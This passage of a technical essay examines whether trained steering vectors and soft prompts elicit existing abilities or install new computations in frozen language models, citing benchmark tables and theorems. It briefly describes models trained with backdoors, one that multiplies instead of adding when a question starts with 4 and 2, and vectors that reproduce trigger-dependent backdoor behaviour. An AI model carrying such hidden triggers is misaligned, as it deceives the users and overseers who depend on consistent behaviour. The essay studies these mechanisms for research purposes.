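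The same post reports a failure that is at least as informative. Mack and Turner trained versions of the model to solve these questions normally unless the first two numbers were 4 and 2, in which case the model was to multiply wherever it should have added. They tried various settings by hand but found no vector that brought out this behaviour, although it was presumably in the weights, since they had trained the model to do it. Their method could switch the model from bare answers to written working, but it did not find a change in the arithmetic itself. A search with a labelled target might have done better.

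### A vector in every layer

The best evidence that trained vectors can do a great deal comes from Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*. They place one trainable vector at the end of every layer and add it to the residual stream at every token position:

h ← h + s_ℓ

Here s_ℓ is the vector for layer ℓ. All the original weights stay frozen. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, so training adjusts 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or about 0.0016% of the model's size. A constant added to a layer's output is called a bias, hence the title. One could store these vectors in the model permanently, so this intervention on activations differs little from a very small change to the weights.

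Sinii and colleagues trained the vectors with the reinforcement learning procedure above on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded a response only if it gave the correct answer inside a prescribed box. For comparison, they trained all the weights of each model on the same data.

They tested seven models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, on six benchmarks. These were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and the 2023 edition of AMC (American school competitions), MATH-500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

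| Model | Six benchmarks: unmodified | Vectors | Full tuning | MATH-500: unmodified | Vectors | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 | 0.9 | 57.5 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 | 45.9 | 74.7 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 | 61.7 | 80.0 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 32.2 | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 | 52.2 | 79.9 | 79.3 |
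| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 52.3 | 58.7 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 25.7 | 29.8 |

In six of the seven models, the vectors score within about a point of full tuning on average, and in three of those they score slightly higher. In the Llama base model, they achieve only about 70% of full tuning's gain.

The vectors could not have stored the answers to the test questions, so the improvement does generalise. It even generalised from easier problems to harder ones when Sinii and colleagues trained vectors for four models on the word problems of GSM8K and tested them on the harder MATH problems. The models scored 48.7%, 61.8%, 22.8% and 48.5%, compared with 51.4%, 65.3%, 22.1% and 50.8% when the vectors were trained on MATH itself. Training on the harder problems therefore added at most about 3.5 points, and it added nothing for the Llama base model.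 This means that most of what the vectors learned was not specific to hard mathematics. Transfer from MATH to GSM8K was weaker for the Llama base model, which scored 45.2% on GSM8K with vectors trained on MATH and 70.4% with vectors trained on GSM8K.

In the same experiment, constant vectors scored four to seven points below full tuning on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in all four combinations of training and test set. Sinii and colleagues also trained a LoRA, a small low-rank change to the weights, on one matrix in each layer. It adds B·A·m to the stream, where m is the internal state of the layer's MLP and A and B are small trained matrices, so the added vector can differ from token to token. The LoRA reduced the gap for this model to between 0.7 and 1.6 points. It beat the constant vectors in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, training set and test set.

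A change that can depend on the token clearly helps, even when it is small. On GSM8K, for example, the Llama base model scored 70.4% with vectors, 74.2% with the LoRA and 76.5% with full tuning. Sinii and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they conclude that the LoRA always closes the remaining gap, since here it closed only part of it.

### What the starting scores leave out

The first row of the table shows the most dramatic change, with a model's score on MATH-500 rising from 0.9% to 57.5%. Taken at face value, this suggests that the model gained the ability to do mathematics.

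The starting scores in the GSM8K experiment suggest another explanation. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.6% of the GSM8K problems and 1.5% of the much harder MATH problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model trained specifically for mathematics, scored 29% on both. If a model scores no higher on school word problems than on competition problems, something other than mathematical ability is probably limiting its scores. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so they may never put an answer in the required box, or may keep writing after giving it. A correct answer outside the box is marked wrong. The JSON format had the same effect on Qwen 2.5 7B in Egbuna and colleagues' tests.

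The comparison in the table is slightly unfair to the trained models. Sinii and colleagues tested them with sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability, but tested the unmodified models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Sampling usually lowers accuracy because an occasional unlikely token can lead to a wrong answer.

But reinforcement learning starts from sampled responses, so a sampled baseline shows how far training moved the model. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, report both baselines for two of the models, with new training runs:

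| Six-benchmark average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, sampled | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Unmodified, greedy | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| Vectors in all layers, sampled | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full tuning, sampled | 43.8% | 26.4% |

The vectors raise the Llama model's score by 14.1 points over its sampled baseline. Greedy decoding of the unmodified model achieves 9.8 of those points, or about 70%. For the Qwen model, greedy decoding achieves 10.5 of 28.6 points. Training therefore works in good part by making the model's preferred tokens more probable, so that sampling behaves more like greedy decoding, which makes the model more reliable without teaching it new mathematics.

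It can't be the whole effect, because the Qwen model with vectors is still 18 points above its greedy baseline. Examining single layers explains some of that gap.

### The last layer and the word "To"

With vectors in all layers, it is hard to tell what each one does. For the same two models, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* therefore trains one vector at a time, each at a single layer, with everything else unchanged.

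Nothing comes after the last layer except a normalisation step and the final matrix W. Leaving out the normalisation, a vector s at the last layer changes the model's raw token scores from Wh to

W(h + s) = Wh + Ws

The extra term Ws is the same for every question and at every position, so the vector can only make certain tokens more likely and others less likely throughout. It can't carry out a calculation, and it would be useless for the two lookup tables.

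Yet training only this vector raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 14.3% to 29.4%, just over half of the gain from full tuning. When Sinii and colleagues compared the vector with the rows of the final matrix, the closest row was the one for the token "To". On 1,000 training problems, the vector's largest effect was to raise the probability of "To" as the first word of the response. The bias is equally large at every later position, but there one token is usually already much more likely than the others, so a small bias doesn't change the outcome.

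They then removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt. The unmodified model improved by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. A response that begins with "To" naturally continues as something like "To solve this problem, we need to", followed by the working.

The prefix helped by about the same amount under greedy decoding, raising the unmodified model from 24.8% to roughly 35%. Vectors in all layers reach 42.9% with sampling. The one-word prefix and greedy decoding therefore account for nearly three quarters of the 28.6 points that training appeared to add. Other simple changes to the prompt might reduce the remaining seven or so points further.

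The Llama model shows a weaker version of the same effect. Its last-layer vector favours variants of "Step" and "final", though it isn't closely aligned with any single token, and it closes only a modest part of the gap to full tuning. Ending the prompt with "Step" also improved the unmodified model. Under greedy decoding, this prefix worked better than the vector, perhaps because the prefix acts only once while the vector also disturbs every later token. Vectors trained on a different set of problems still favour "To" in Qwen and "Step" in Llama.

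### One layer earlier

A vector at the penultimate layer still passes through one complete layer, whose attention and MLP can transform it. It improved the Qwen model more than the last-layer vector did, raising the model's score to about 37%.

Sinii and colleagues tested which parts of the final layer are responsible for the gain by adding the vector at different points. When they added it only after the whole layer, accuracy fell to about the level of the last-layer vector, so the gain depends on the final layer processing the vector. When they added it after attention but before the MLP, more than half of the gain remained, so much of it comes from how the MLP processes the vector.

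Most of the rest came through a single attention head, and only through its values, the part that determines what information the head copies. The vector had little effect on the parts that determine where the head looks. The reason is simple. A head takes a weighted average over token positions, with weights aⱼ that add up to 1. If every position's input uⱼ gets the same added vector s, the head's average becomes

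Σ aⱼ(uⱼ + s)V = Σ aⱼuⱼV + sV

where V is the head's value matrix. The additional term sV doesn't depend on the weights, so it reaches the stream regardless of which tokens the head attends to. The head acts as a fixed conversion from one constant vector into another. A vector trained directly at the point between attention and the MLP did just as well as the penultimate-layer vector, as one would expect if the route through attention added nothing essential.

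In the generated text, the vector again promotes "To" at the start. It also replaces "solution" with "calculations" in one example and makes line breaks and the Python comment symbol more likely. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the preference for process words may stop the model from ending its response too early. These effects all change how the model writes, and none involves a new way of working out an answer.

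For Llama, about 70% of the penultimate vector's gain bypasses attention, and no single head accounts for the rest. The absolute gain is modest. A vector trained between attention and the MLP performed as well as the penultimate one and reached 19.9% with sampling, which is below the unmodified model's 21.5% with greedy decoding.

### The middle layers

Vectors in the first and middle layers are more plausible candidates for installing a new computation, because many later layers can still process them. They also work best in Qwen, where a single vector at layer 16 of 28 reached 40.1%, less than three points below the score with vectors in all layers. In Llama, the best single vector in the first 22 layers reached 24.7%. Vectors at two late layers in Qwen reached only about 21%, much lower than at neighbouring layers, because of the normalisation step at the start of a later layer.

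An early vector may travel up the stream and become the vector that training would have found at a later layer. Sinii and colleagues tested this by measuring how the vector changed the state at every later layer. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

One layer after the injection, the change was still nearly the same for all tokens, with a similarity of at least 0.8 to the average change. It varied more in later layers, though in the Qwen model the similarity never fell below 0.3. But at each later layer, the change was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there. Perpendicular vectors can still have the same effect, so Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals. These were less accurate than the originals. The early vectors therefore seem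 to use the intervening layers in their own ways.

The differences had mostly disappeared by the end of the network. In the Qwen model, the average changes caused by vectors at any two layers before the last had a similarity of at least 0.75 just before the final matrix. The last-layer vector's similarity to the others was only about 0.21. So the vectors act differently within the network but have a similar average effect on the output. This fits a general change in the style of the response better than many separate new algorithms. However, averaging over tokens hides how a vector's effect differs from one token to the next, and a real computation would be found in those differences.

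*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* tried to interpret the Llama Instruct model's vectors at several depths, after training on GSM8K, by comparing them with the final matrix, as with "To". At layer 30, the closest tokens were connecting words such as "because", "therefore" and "however", including their equivalents in other languages. At layer 17, they were words such as "correctness", "precision" and "confirmation". At layer 2, they were programming terms and proper names, including Pelosi and Switzerland.

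The layer-30 result is plausible because the model does almost no further computation between that layer and the output. The interpretation of layer 17 as a stage that checks each step is much less certain, and the one for layer 2 is weaker still, because dozens of attention and MLP blocks transform those vectors before they reach the final matrix. The paper acknowledges this limitation. A language model also grouped the tokens into topics, and it would probably have found a topic for many lists of 50 tokens.

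*Small Vectors, Big Effects* describes the middle-layer mechanisms as hard to localise and leaves them unexplained. The middle-layer vectors have the highest accuracy and can act through the most layers, so the least explained results are the most important evidence on whether a vector can install a new computation.

### Moving vectors between related models

Sinii and colleagues also inserted vectors trained on one model into another with the same dimensions and a shared origin. They measured the gain as a fraction of what the second model achieves with its own vectors.

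Vectors from the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model gave the Instruct version 94% of the gain it gets from its own vectors. For Llama, the figure was 74%. Transfer from Instruct to base gave 38% for Qwen and 28% for Llama. Between the general and mathematical versions of the 7B model, transfer gave 74% in one direction and 32% in the other. In one case, vectors from the mathematical version made the 7B Instruct model worse.

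If a vector still works in a model with somewhat different weights, both models must contain the structures it relies on, most likely because of the training they shared. This supports elicitation, at least for the base models, because their vectors work in versions that had further training of a different kind. It doesn't rule out installation, since a vector could combine shared structures in a new way in both models.

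### What it means to match full tuning

The main result compares vectors with full tuning, but equal scores don't show whether the vectors installed new computations. They probably did if full tuning did. However, full tuning may mostly make existing abilities more reliable, in which case the vectors only had to do the same, a much smaller achievement.

The pass@k results of Yue and colleagues suggest that full tuning mostly elicits abilities the model already has, at least for mathematics of this kind. Sinii and colleagues cite similar findings as part of their motivation, and see their own result as further evidence that this training amplifies existing abilities.

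In an appendix, they go further and claim that their results directly support the view that steering vectors can only amplify existing features. But their argument takes that view as a "working assumption". Without that assumption, the scores show only that a small number of trained values is enough, and an installed computation might also need only a few.

The training signal provides a better argument for elicitation. A question on which all sampled responses fail contributes nothing to the gradient, so at first the vectors learn only from problems that the unmodified model sometimes solves. Even a very weak model solves enough problems for learning to begin. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 0.63% of GSM8K questions correctly, and training on that set used 64 responses per question. If every question had the same chance of being answered correctly, about one in three would have at least one correct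 response among the 64. This early learning is elicitation by definition, because the model could already produce the rewarded responses.

Later in training, as the vectors improve, the model may begin to solve problems it had never solved before, and training on those successes can then improve the vectors further. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that staged reinforcement learning can lead a model to solve new problems in this way when it trains the weights. It is an open question whether it can do so when it trains only the vectors.

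One could test this by giving the unmodified model the problems that the vectors solve, with "To" at the end of the prompt, a few worked examples and at least 64 attempts at each problem. Any problems it never solved would be candidates for cases where the vectors may have installed a new computation. The scores in the two papers by Sinii and colleagues can't replace this test, because they give average accuracy rather than the number of problems solved at least once. For example, Qwen2.5-14B rose from 3.3% to 15.4% on the 2025 AIME, one of the more impressive gains. But the exam has 30 problems and the unmodified model answered each one once, so 3.3% is a single correct answer, which doesn't show how many problems it would have solved with 64 attempts at each.

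All these models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the vectors act in every forward pass along the way. Even if a vector were proven to have given one of these models a new computation, that would not show that a vector can make a model chain several steps in a single pass.

### Directions that base models already have

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue firmly that training a reasoning model elicits behaviour the base model already has. They steered base models with vectors for different reasoning behaviours, switching the vectors on for only about 12% of the tokens. This recovered up to 91% of the gap between base models and "thinking" models, which have had extra training to write long chains of reasoning.

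The base models' weights did not change, so the models evidently already had much of what they needed. The result is weaker evidence about a single fixed vector, because something outside the base model had to choose which vector to apply and when. That choice may be a substantial part of solving a problem, and the title describes it as what the thinking models learn.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model notices a possible mistake and tries another approach. They found a direction in the activations of the Llama 3.1 8B base model that did not cause backtracking in that model. But it did make a reasoning model built from the base model backtrack more often.

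The base model has the direction but apparently lacks the later computation that turns it into backtracking, and further training of the weights supplied that computation. This is a problem for the simplest version of the elicitation view, in which the model already has everything it needs and the behaviour only has to be triggered. It is also a problem for the idea that a vector can install a new computation, because adding this vector to the frozen model did not make up for what was missing. A different vector might have done so, since this one came from recorded activations and not from a search for a vector that produces backtracking.

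Fixed vectors also explain some behaviour that looks like reasoning. In out-of-context reasoning, a model trained on scattered examples acts on a conclusion that none of the examples states. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) finds that in many published cases, training a LoRA on the examples amounts to adding a constant vector that steers the model towards a general concept. Vectors trained from scratch produced the same generalisation. They worked even for backdoors, where the model is supposed to misbehave only when a trigger appears, so one would expect the change to depend on the input.

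The vector only selects a concept, but it can change the model's behaviour on many topics because the frozen weights already connect the concept to them. Someone who saw only this broad change might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to draw inferences.

### Trained vectors for a new operation

Nobody knows exactly what the models in the mathematics experiments could already do. The digit operations in *Skill Neologisms* are a better test of whether training a vector can install a new computation, because Berthon and colleagues chose which operations their model learned before they froze it. They then trained soft prompts that add operations and combine with other skills. Every layer can process these vectors because they enter with the input.

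The new operation that turns odd digits into 0 and even digits into 1 is the reverse of one the model already had. The trained vectors might therefore make the model apply the old operation and swap its two outputs, or add 1 to every digit first. Either would count as installation if the frozen model could not do this beforehand.

The trained vectors could also store a memorised table. The operation treats each digit separately, so a table of ten entries, each 0 or 1, describes it completely. That is ten bits, and the 20 trained vectors can hold far more. Testing on new digit strings doesn't exclude this possibility, because they are made up of the same ten digits. To exclude it, the experimenter could leave one digit out of all the training strings. A model that combines the old operations should handle the missing digit, while a memorised table would have no entry for it. With only two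 possible outputs, a guess would be right half the time, so the test would have to be repeated with different digits left out.

To check the frozen model, one can prompt it to add 1 and apply the old odd-even operation in sequence, using its existing names for both and no trained vectors. If it answers correctly, the new vectors are a shorter name for something it could already do. If it fails, even with worked examples and many samples, and the trained vectors still work on digits left out of their training, there is a strong case that training installed a new computation.

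## What added vectors can and cannot make frozen weights compute

Some limits on an added vector follow from the arithmetic of a transformer, so they apply however the vector was found. They are strict within a single layer, but most weaken once several layers process the result.

Any vector v that only passes through a matrix W adds the same constant Wv to every output, like the last-layer vector that favoured "To", so it doesn't change how the output depends on the input. Adding more linear maps wouldn't help, because a stack of linear maps is also a linear map. The vector can change that dependence only if it passes through a nonlinear step. A transformer has such steps in its attention, MLP activation functions and normalisation.

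### One attention layer

Attention computes a query qᵢ from the state at each position i and a key kⱼ from the state at each position j. The score qᵢ·kⱼ measures how well they match. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 (leaving out a constant scale factor):

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(qᵢ·kᵣ)

Now add the same v to every token, ignoring normalisation and positions for the moment. Queries and keys are linear in the state, so every query shifts by a fixed vector a and every key by a fixed vector b:

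(qᵢ + a)·(kⱼ + b) = qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·b + a·kⱼ + a·b

The terms qᵢ·b and a·b are the same for every j, so they multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Only the third new term, a·kⱼ, remains, and it favours some tokens over others in the same way for every query.

Suppose one query gives 80% of its attention to token A and 20% to token B, while another does the reverse. A vector can multiply the odds in favour of A, but only by the same factor for both queries. A factor of 16 raises A's share to 98% for the first query and 80% for the second. No single factor can swap the two queries' attention patterns, because a swap requires dividing the first query's odds by 16 and multiplying the second's by 16. Training the query and key matrices can produce the swap because it changes the term qᵢ·kⱼ.

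Real models are somewhat less restricted. Many rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The term qᵢ·b then varies with the distance between the tokens and no longer cancels, so the vector can make some queries attend more to nearby tokens and others to distant ones. Normalisation also prevents exact cancellation, because it rescales each state by a different amount. Neither effect lets the vector arbitrarily change how queries are compared with keys.

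Most of the theory concerns trained vectors in extra positions, not vectors added to existing ones. A soft prompt places them in the input. Prefix-tuning places new ones at the start of the sequence in every layer. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) worked out the effect on attention in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*. With a prefix of one vector s, each token gives a share αᵢ of its attention to the prefix and divides the rest among the other tokens in the old proportions:

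A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − αᵢ)Aᵢⱼ

If a token gave 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another, and the prefix takes half, the shares become 30% and 15%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second. The output of the attention head changes from tᵢ to

t′ᵢ = αᵢVs + (1 − αᵢ)tᵢ

where V is the head's value matrix. The prefix pulls every output towards the same vector Vs, and the content of the text affects only the strength of the pull. Several prefix vectors could pull in several directions. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, however, attention fell on the prefix positions in nearly the same proportions for every input. An added vector has slightly more freedom within the layer, since a·kⱼ can favour one word of the text over another.

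### A hidden absolute value

An MLP gives the vector more to work with. Each of its units takes a weighted sum of the input, adds a constant bias and applies an activation function. A common one is relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider two units that read a single number x between −10 and 10:

f(x) = relu(x − 10) + relu(−x − 10)

Both units are off throughout this range, so the output is always zero. Adding 10 inside both units gives

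relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|

The network's weights already had the right form to compute absolute values, but the biases kept both units off. Someone who had seen only the zeros would have had no reason to think the network could do this.

No such shift can give the function three kinks (points where its slope changes). Each unit contributes one kink, at the value of x where it switches on. With shifts b₁ and b₂, the two kinks are at 10 − b₁ and b₂ − 10. The function ||x| − 5| has kinks at −5, 0 and 5, so it needs a third unit, which no added vector can provide, however large.

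Adding 10 to x itself would not produce |x| either, because it raises the input of one unit and lowers that of the other. To raise both, the stream must contain a second number u that feeds both units with the same sign:

relu(x + u − 10) + relu(−x + u − 10)

In a toy network with state (x, u), where u is normally zero, adding the vector (0, 10) makes the frozen weights compute |x|. A real model may have no direction that shifts the relevant units as needed. In GPT-2-XL, each MLP has 6,400 hidden units but the residual stream has only 1,600 dimensions, so adding a vector cannot set every unit's shift independently.

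If some prompt leads the earlier layers to write 10 into u, the unmodified model could already compute |x|, and the vector only elicits it. If no prompt does, the vector has installed |x| by the definition used here, although the two units have the same weights in both cases.

It can be very hard to show that no prompt works. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a text prompt of limited length makes a given transformer solve a given task, even if the task is a single question. No known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly, so a failed search for a prompt seldom proves that none exists.

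### What changes over several layers

A vector shifts every token's state equally, but the MLP's response to that shift depends on the state. The same v may switch on one set of units for one token and another set for the next. By the next attention layer, the tokens have moved by different amounts, so each query has its own shift aᵢ and each key its own shift bⱼ:

(qᵢ + aᵢ)·(kⱼ + bⱼ) = qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·bⱼ + aᵢ·kⱼ + aᵢ·bⱼ

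The terms qᵢ·bⱼ and aᵢ·bⱼ no longer cancel, and they depend on the content of both tokens. So a constant vector can cause attention patterns in a later layer that it could not cause in the layer where it is added. This fits Sinii and colleagues' finding that the change varied more from token to token in later layers.

Petrov and colleagues also calculated how a prefix affects the next attention layer when there is no MLP in between. Apart from scale factors, each new term in their calculation depends on only one token. They argue that even with MLPs, a prefix is an inefficient way to change a model, because the frozen weights fix how information from different tokens combines.

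Depth therefore removes the strict limit on attention patterns, but the vector still can't produce arbitrary patterns, because all the shifts aᵢ and bⱼ result from the same few thousand numbers passing through the same frozen layers. The vector also doesn't add layers, so it can't increase the number of sequential operations a forward pass can perform.

### Sorting digits with a trained prefix

Petrov and colleagues tested their analysis on small transformers. They trained one with a single layer and a single attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. When they then trained all its weights to sort in descending order, it reached 85%. When they instead trained only a prefix of one vector, it reached 0%. This agrees with the calculation for a single layer, because the model attends to the smallest digits first and a prefix can't reverse that order.

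A 40-layer model learned four tasks on digits: sorting them in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding 1 to each, and adding 2 to each. Nothing in the input specified the task, so the model performed one of them more or less at random. A prefix of ten vectors per layer, trained for one task, made the model perform that task every time, so the prefix clearly elicited a computation the model had already learned.

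They then trained prefixes for two tasks the model had never seen. Accuracy rose from 0% to 93% when the task was to sort the digits in ascending order and add 1 to each. It reached only 1% when the task was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence, so that 2, 6, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2.

The 93% result comes close to installing a new computation. The model had both skills but did not combine them, and it could not have memorised the answers, because there are about a billion possible sequences of ten digits from 0 to 7. It writes each output digit in one forward pass, so it has to pick the right digit and add 1 within that pass. Petrov and colleagues did not try giving the unmodified model worked examples, although prompting offers little scope with a model trained only on digits. Their prefix also used 400 vectors across all the layers, rather than a single steering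 vector.

Counting repeats isn't difficult for a transformer. In a four-layer model with the same training, a LoRA on the MLPs achieved 92%, while a prefix of 12 vectors with the same number of trained values achieved 0%. So the number of trained values can't explain the prefix's failure.

The abstract of the paper's first version stated that these methods "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". The revised abstract of April 2024 states that they "may not be able to". The weaker wording is right for deep models, since the strict result covers one layer and a failed attempt to train a prefix doesn't prove that no working prefix exists.

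### Transformers built to obey any prompt

Several theorems appear to contradict these limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any desired precision there is a transformer that, given the right soft prompt, approximates any function in a very broad class. The class contains every function whose output changes at most L times as fast as its input, for some fixed L.

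Their proof divides the range of every input and output number into small steps, which leaves a finite list of functions. The prompt selects one function from the list, and the transformer must be able to compute every function on it. The list grows rapidly as the input and output include more numbers. If the input and output are single numbers with ten steps each, there are 10¹⁰ functions. If each consists of two such numbers, there are 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰.

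Petrov and colleagues (2023) build a transformer that reads a lookup table from one trained vector. For three-bit strings, the vector contains eight numbers, one giving the output for each possible input, and the weights select the one that matches the input. The vector can specify any of 8⁸ tables, about 16.8 million, while an ordinary token in the same position could select only eight of them. With such a transformer, an experimenter could chain g and c by writing the combined table into the vector, even if the model could compute neither function.

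Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) reduce the required model size in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*. They prove that a single attention head with a prefix can approximate any continuous function. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the number of layers has to grow only in proportion to the sequence length. They also bound the prefix length needed for a given precision.

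*Ask, and it shall be given* proves the most general result, that one transformer of finite size can compute every computable function if it gets the right prompt. A fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of sequential operations, so this transformer has to spread long computations over many forward passes. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to reasoning within a single pass.

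These proofs depend on weights the mathematician chose with prompting in mind. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) also replaces the activation function in the first MLP with one designed so that short prompts are enough. The theorems establish that some transformer can follow every prompt of the required kind, but an experimenter needs to know whether a particular pretrained model, which learned its weights by predicting text, can do the same.

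*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection and calculates how long a prompt one published construction needs to store two question-and-answer pairs. At the width of BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, the length exceeds 10^(10⁶⁴⁰), far more than the number of atoms in the universe (about 10⁸⁰).

### Random weights

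Random weights avoid that objection because nobody chose them to suit the prompt. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2025), Williams and colleagues prove that a wide enough network with random weights can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs when training adjusts only the biases.

Two units can't produce ||x| − 5|, which has three kinks. But many thousands of random units are likely to include some close to the ones needed, and large negative biases can select these by switching off the others.

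This requires a huge surplus of units and a separately adjustable bias for each one. In GPT-2-XL, a vector added to the residual stream has fewer entries than a single MLP has units. Switching off most of a pretrained model would also destroy the abilities the vector is supposed to combine.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a similar result for soft prompts. A single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function that is smooth in a certain sense, with a separate prompt for each function. The prompt in effect supplies known values of the function, and attention imitates a standard statistical method that estimates the value at a new point by averaging the known values, giving nearby points more weight. The number of prompt vectors, their size and the width of the network trade off against one another.

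Interpolation would work poorly for the lookup tables because similar strings don't have similar outputs, so the prompt would have to contain every row. The theorem also relies on extra positions that attention can choose between, which a vector added to the existing tokens doesn't provide.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also prove a limit on soft prompts for a given single-layer transformer, under mild assumptions about its weights. They construct two examples that end in the same token and show that no soft prompt of any length makes the layer give the right output for both.

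The last token has the same query in both examples, so its attention produces the same average of the prompt vectors in both. Only the weight of that average relative to the rest of the input can differ. The prompt therefore pulls both outputs towards the same point, and for some pairs of desired outputs, no single point works for both. In an experiment with ten-dimensional vectors, the error stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length. Training the MLP, or adding a small LoRA to it, reduced the error almost to zero.

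Their extension to many layers needs a much stronger condition: the attention and the MLP of every layer must always bring different inputs closer together. Under this condition, no prompt can make the whole network map two different inputs to exactly the same output. But a language model can answer "yes" to two questions without producing identical outputs, because "yes" only has to be the most probable token both times. The theorem therefore excludes little of practical interest. The condition also limits the size of the prompt vectors, and when Wang, Chauhan and colleagues trained soft prompts for LLaMA 7B, the vectors kept growing until the error levelled off.

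### How many answers fit in a prompt

The main theorems of Meyer and colleagues apply to any transformer, whatever its weights, and use a counting argument. Suppose the prompt vectors have a maximum size, and a small change to the prompt changes the output by at most L times as much. Then only a limited number of prompts have distinguishable effects at a given precision. Each additional question with an arbitrary answer multiplies the number of possible answer lists. With enough questions, the lists far outnumber the distinguishable prompts, so most lists have no prompt that produces them.

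If the prompt has p vectors and each answer is m tokens long, the number k of arbitrary answers that it can reliably store is at most

k ≈ C · p / m

where C depends on L, the maximum size and the precision. Doubling the length of the prompt therefore at most doubles this limit. L can be very large in a deep network, which makes C large too, so the theorem is compatible with one vector holding a text of 1,568 tokens, as Kuratov and colleagues found.

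Meyer and colleagues also prove that the number of answers is capped no matter how long the prompt is. They present this as a formal account of why language models do worse with long contexts, but the cap is too high to explain failures at any length people use. In their formula, it is at least of the order of (2Lr)ᵈ, where r is the maximum size of the vectors and d is the width of the model. If 2Lr were only 2, a model 768 numbers wide would have a cap of more than 10²³⁰ answers.

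Both theorems limit the memorising of arbitrary answers. A rule can take up far less space than its results, since "apply g, then c" is one instruction however large the two tables are. An experimenter could use this difference by choosing tables too large for the vector to memorise. Specifying an arbitrary one-to-one table on 13-bit strings takes about 95,000 bits, while a vector of 1,600 32-bit numbers holds 51,200. If a frozen model had learned two such tables and one fixed vector made it chain them correctly on all 8,192 inputs, the vector could not be storing the whole combined table, so the frozen weights would have to supply at least part of it.

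### Coin flips

The theorems don't show what training finds in practice. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, studied this on a task for which they could calculate the best possible prediction. They trained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from one coin, whose probability of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n flips with h heads, the best estimate for the next flip is

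(h + 1) / (n + 2)

They then froze the networks and trained soft prompts of six vectors on sequences of 50 flips from other sources. One source was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. With a soft prompt, both networks predicted its flips as well as possible. The prompt works as if the network had already seen a long run of flips with one head in five. Six ordinary flips can't have the same effect, because the formula gives 2/8, or 25%, with one head among them and 1/8, or 12.5%, with none.

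The other source generated each sequence with either a 20% coin or an 80% coin, chosen with equal probability. No soft prompt reached the best possible prediction in either network, and lengthening the prompt to 25 vectors didn't help. Training all the weights did reach it, as did a LoRA on the transformer.

A good predictor for this source has to adjust quickly to the first few flips and then settle at 20% or 80%. After ten straight heads, it should predict 80%, but the formula gives 11/12, or 92%. A prompt that acts like strong evidence would keep the network from overshooting, but also from adjusting to the first flips. The network's distribution over the coin's bias always has a single peak, while this task needs two. This argument covers only prompts made of ordinary flips, so soft prompts might have avoided the limit, but they did not in these experiments.

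The network was trained on coins close to both of these, but it had no way to represent "one of these two and nothing in between", and the soft prompts could not supply one.

Most surprisingly, soft prompts brought an untrained transformer with random weights close to the best possible prediction, both for the two-coin source and for coins of every bias. They had very little effect on the untrained LSTM. The transformer's improvement can't be explained by elicitation, because it had no trained ability to elicit. The soft prompt gave the frozen transformer a computation that ordinary coin flips placed before the sequence did not.

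The computation is simple, since the prediction depends only on the number of heads and tails so far. Attention with random weights already averages over the flips, so the share of heads is probably present in the state, and the prompt may only need to convert it into a suitable probability. The predictions quickly got worse after 50 flips, the length the prompts were trained on, so the prompts did not produce a rule that works for any number of flips.

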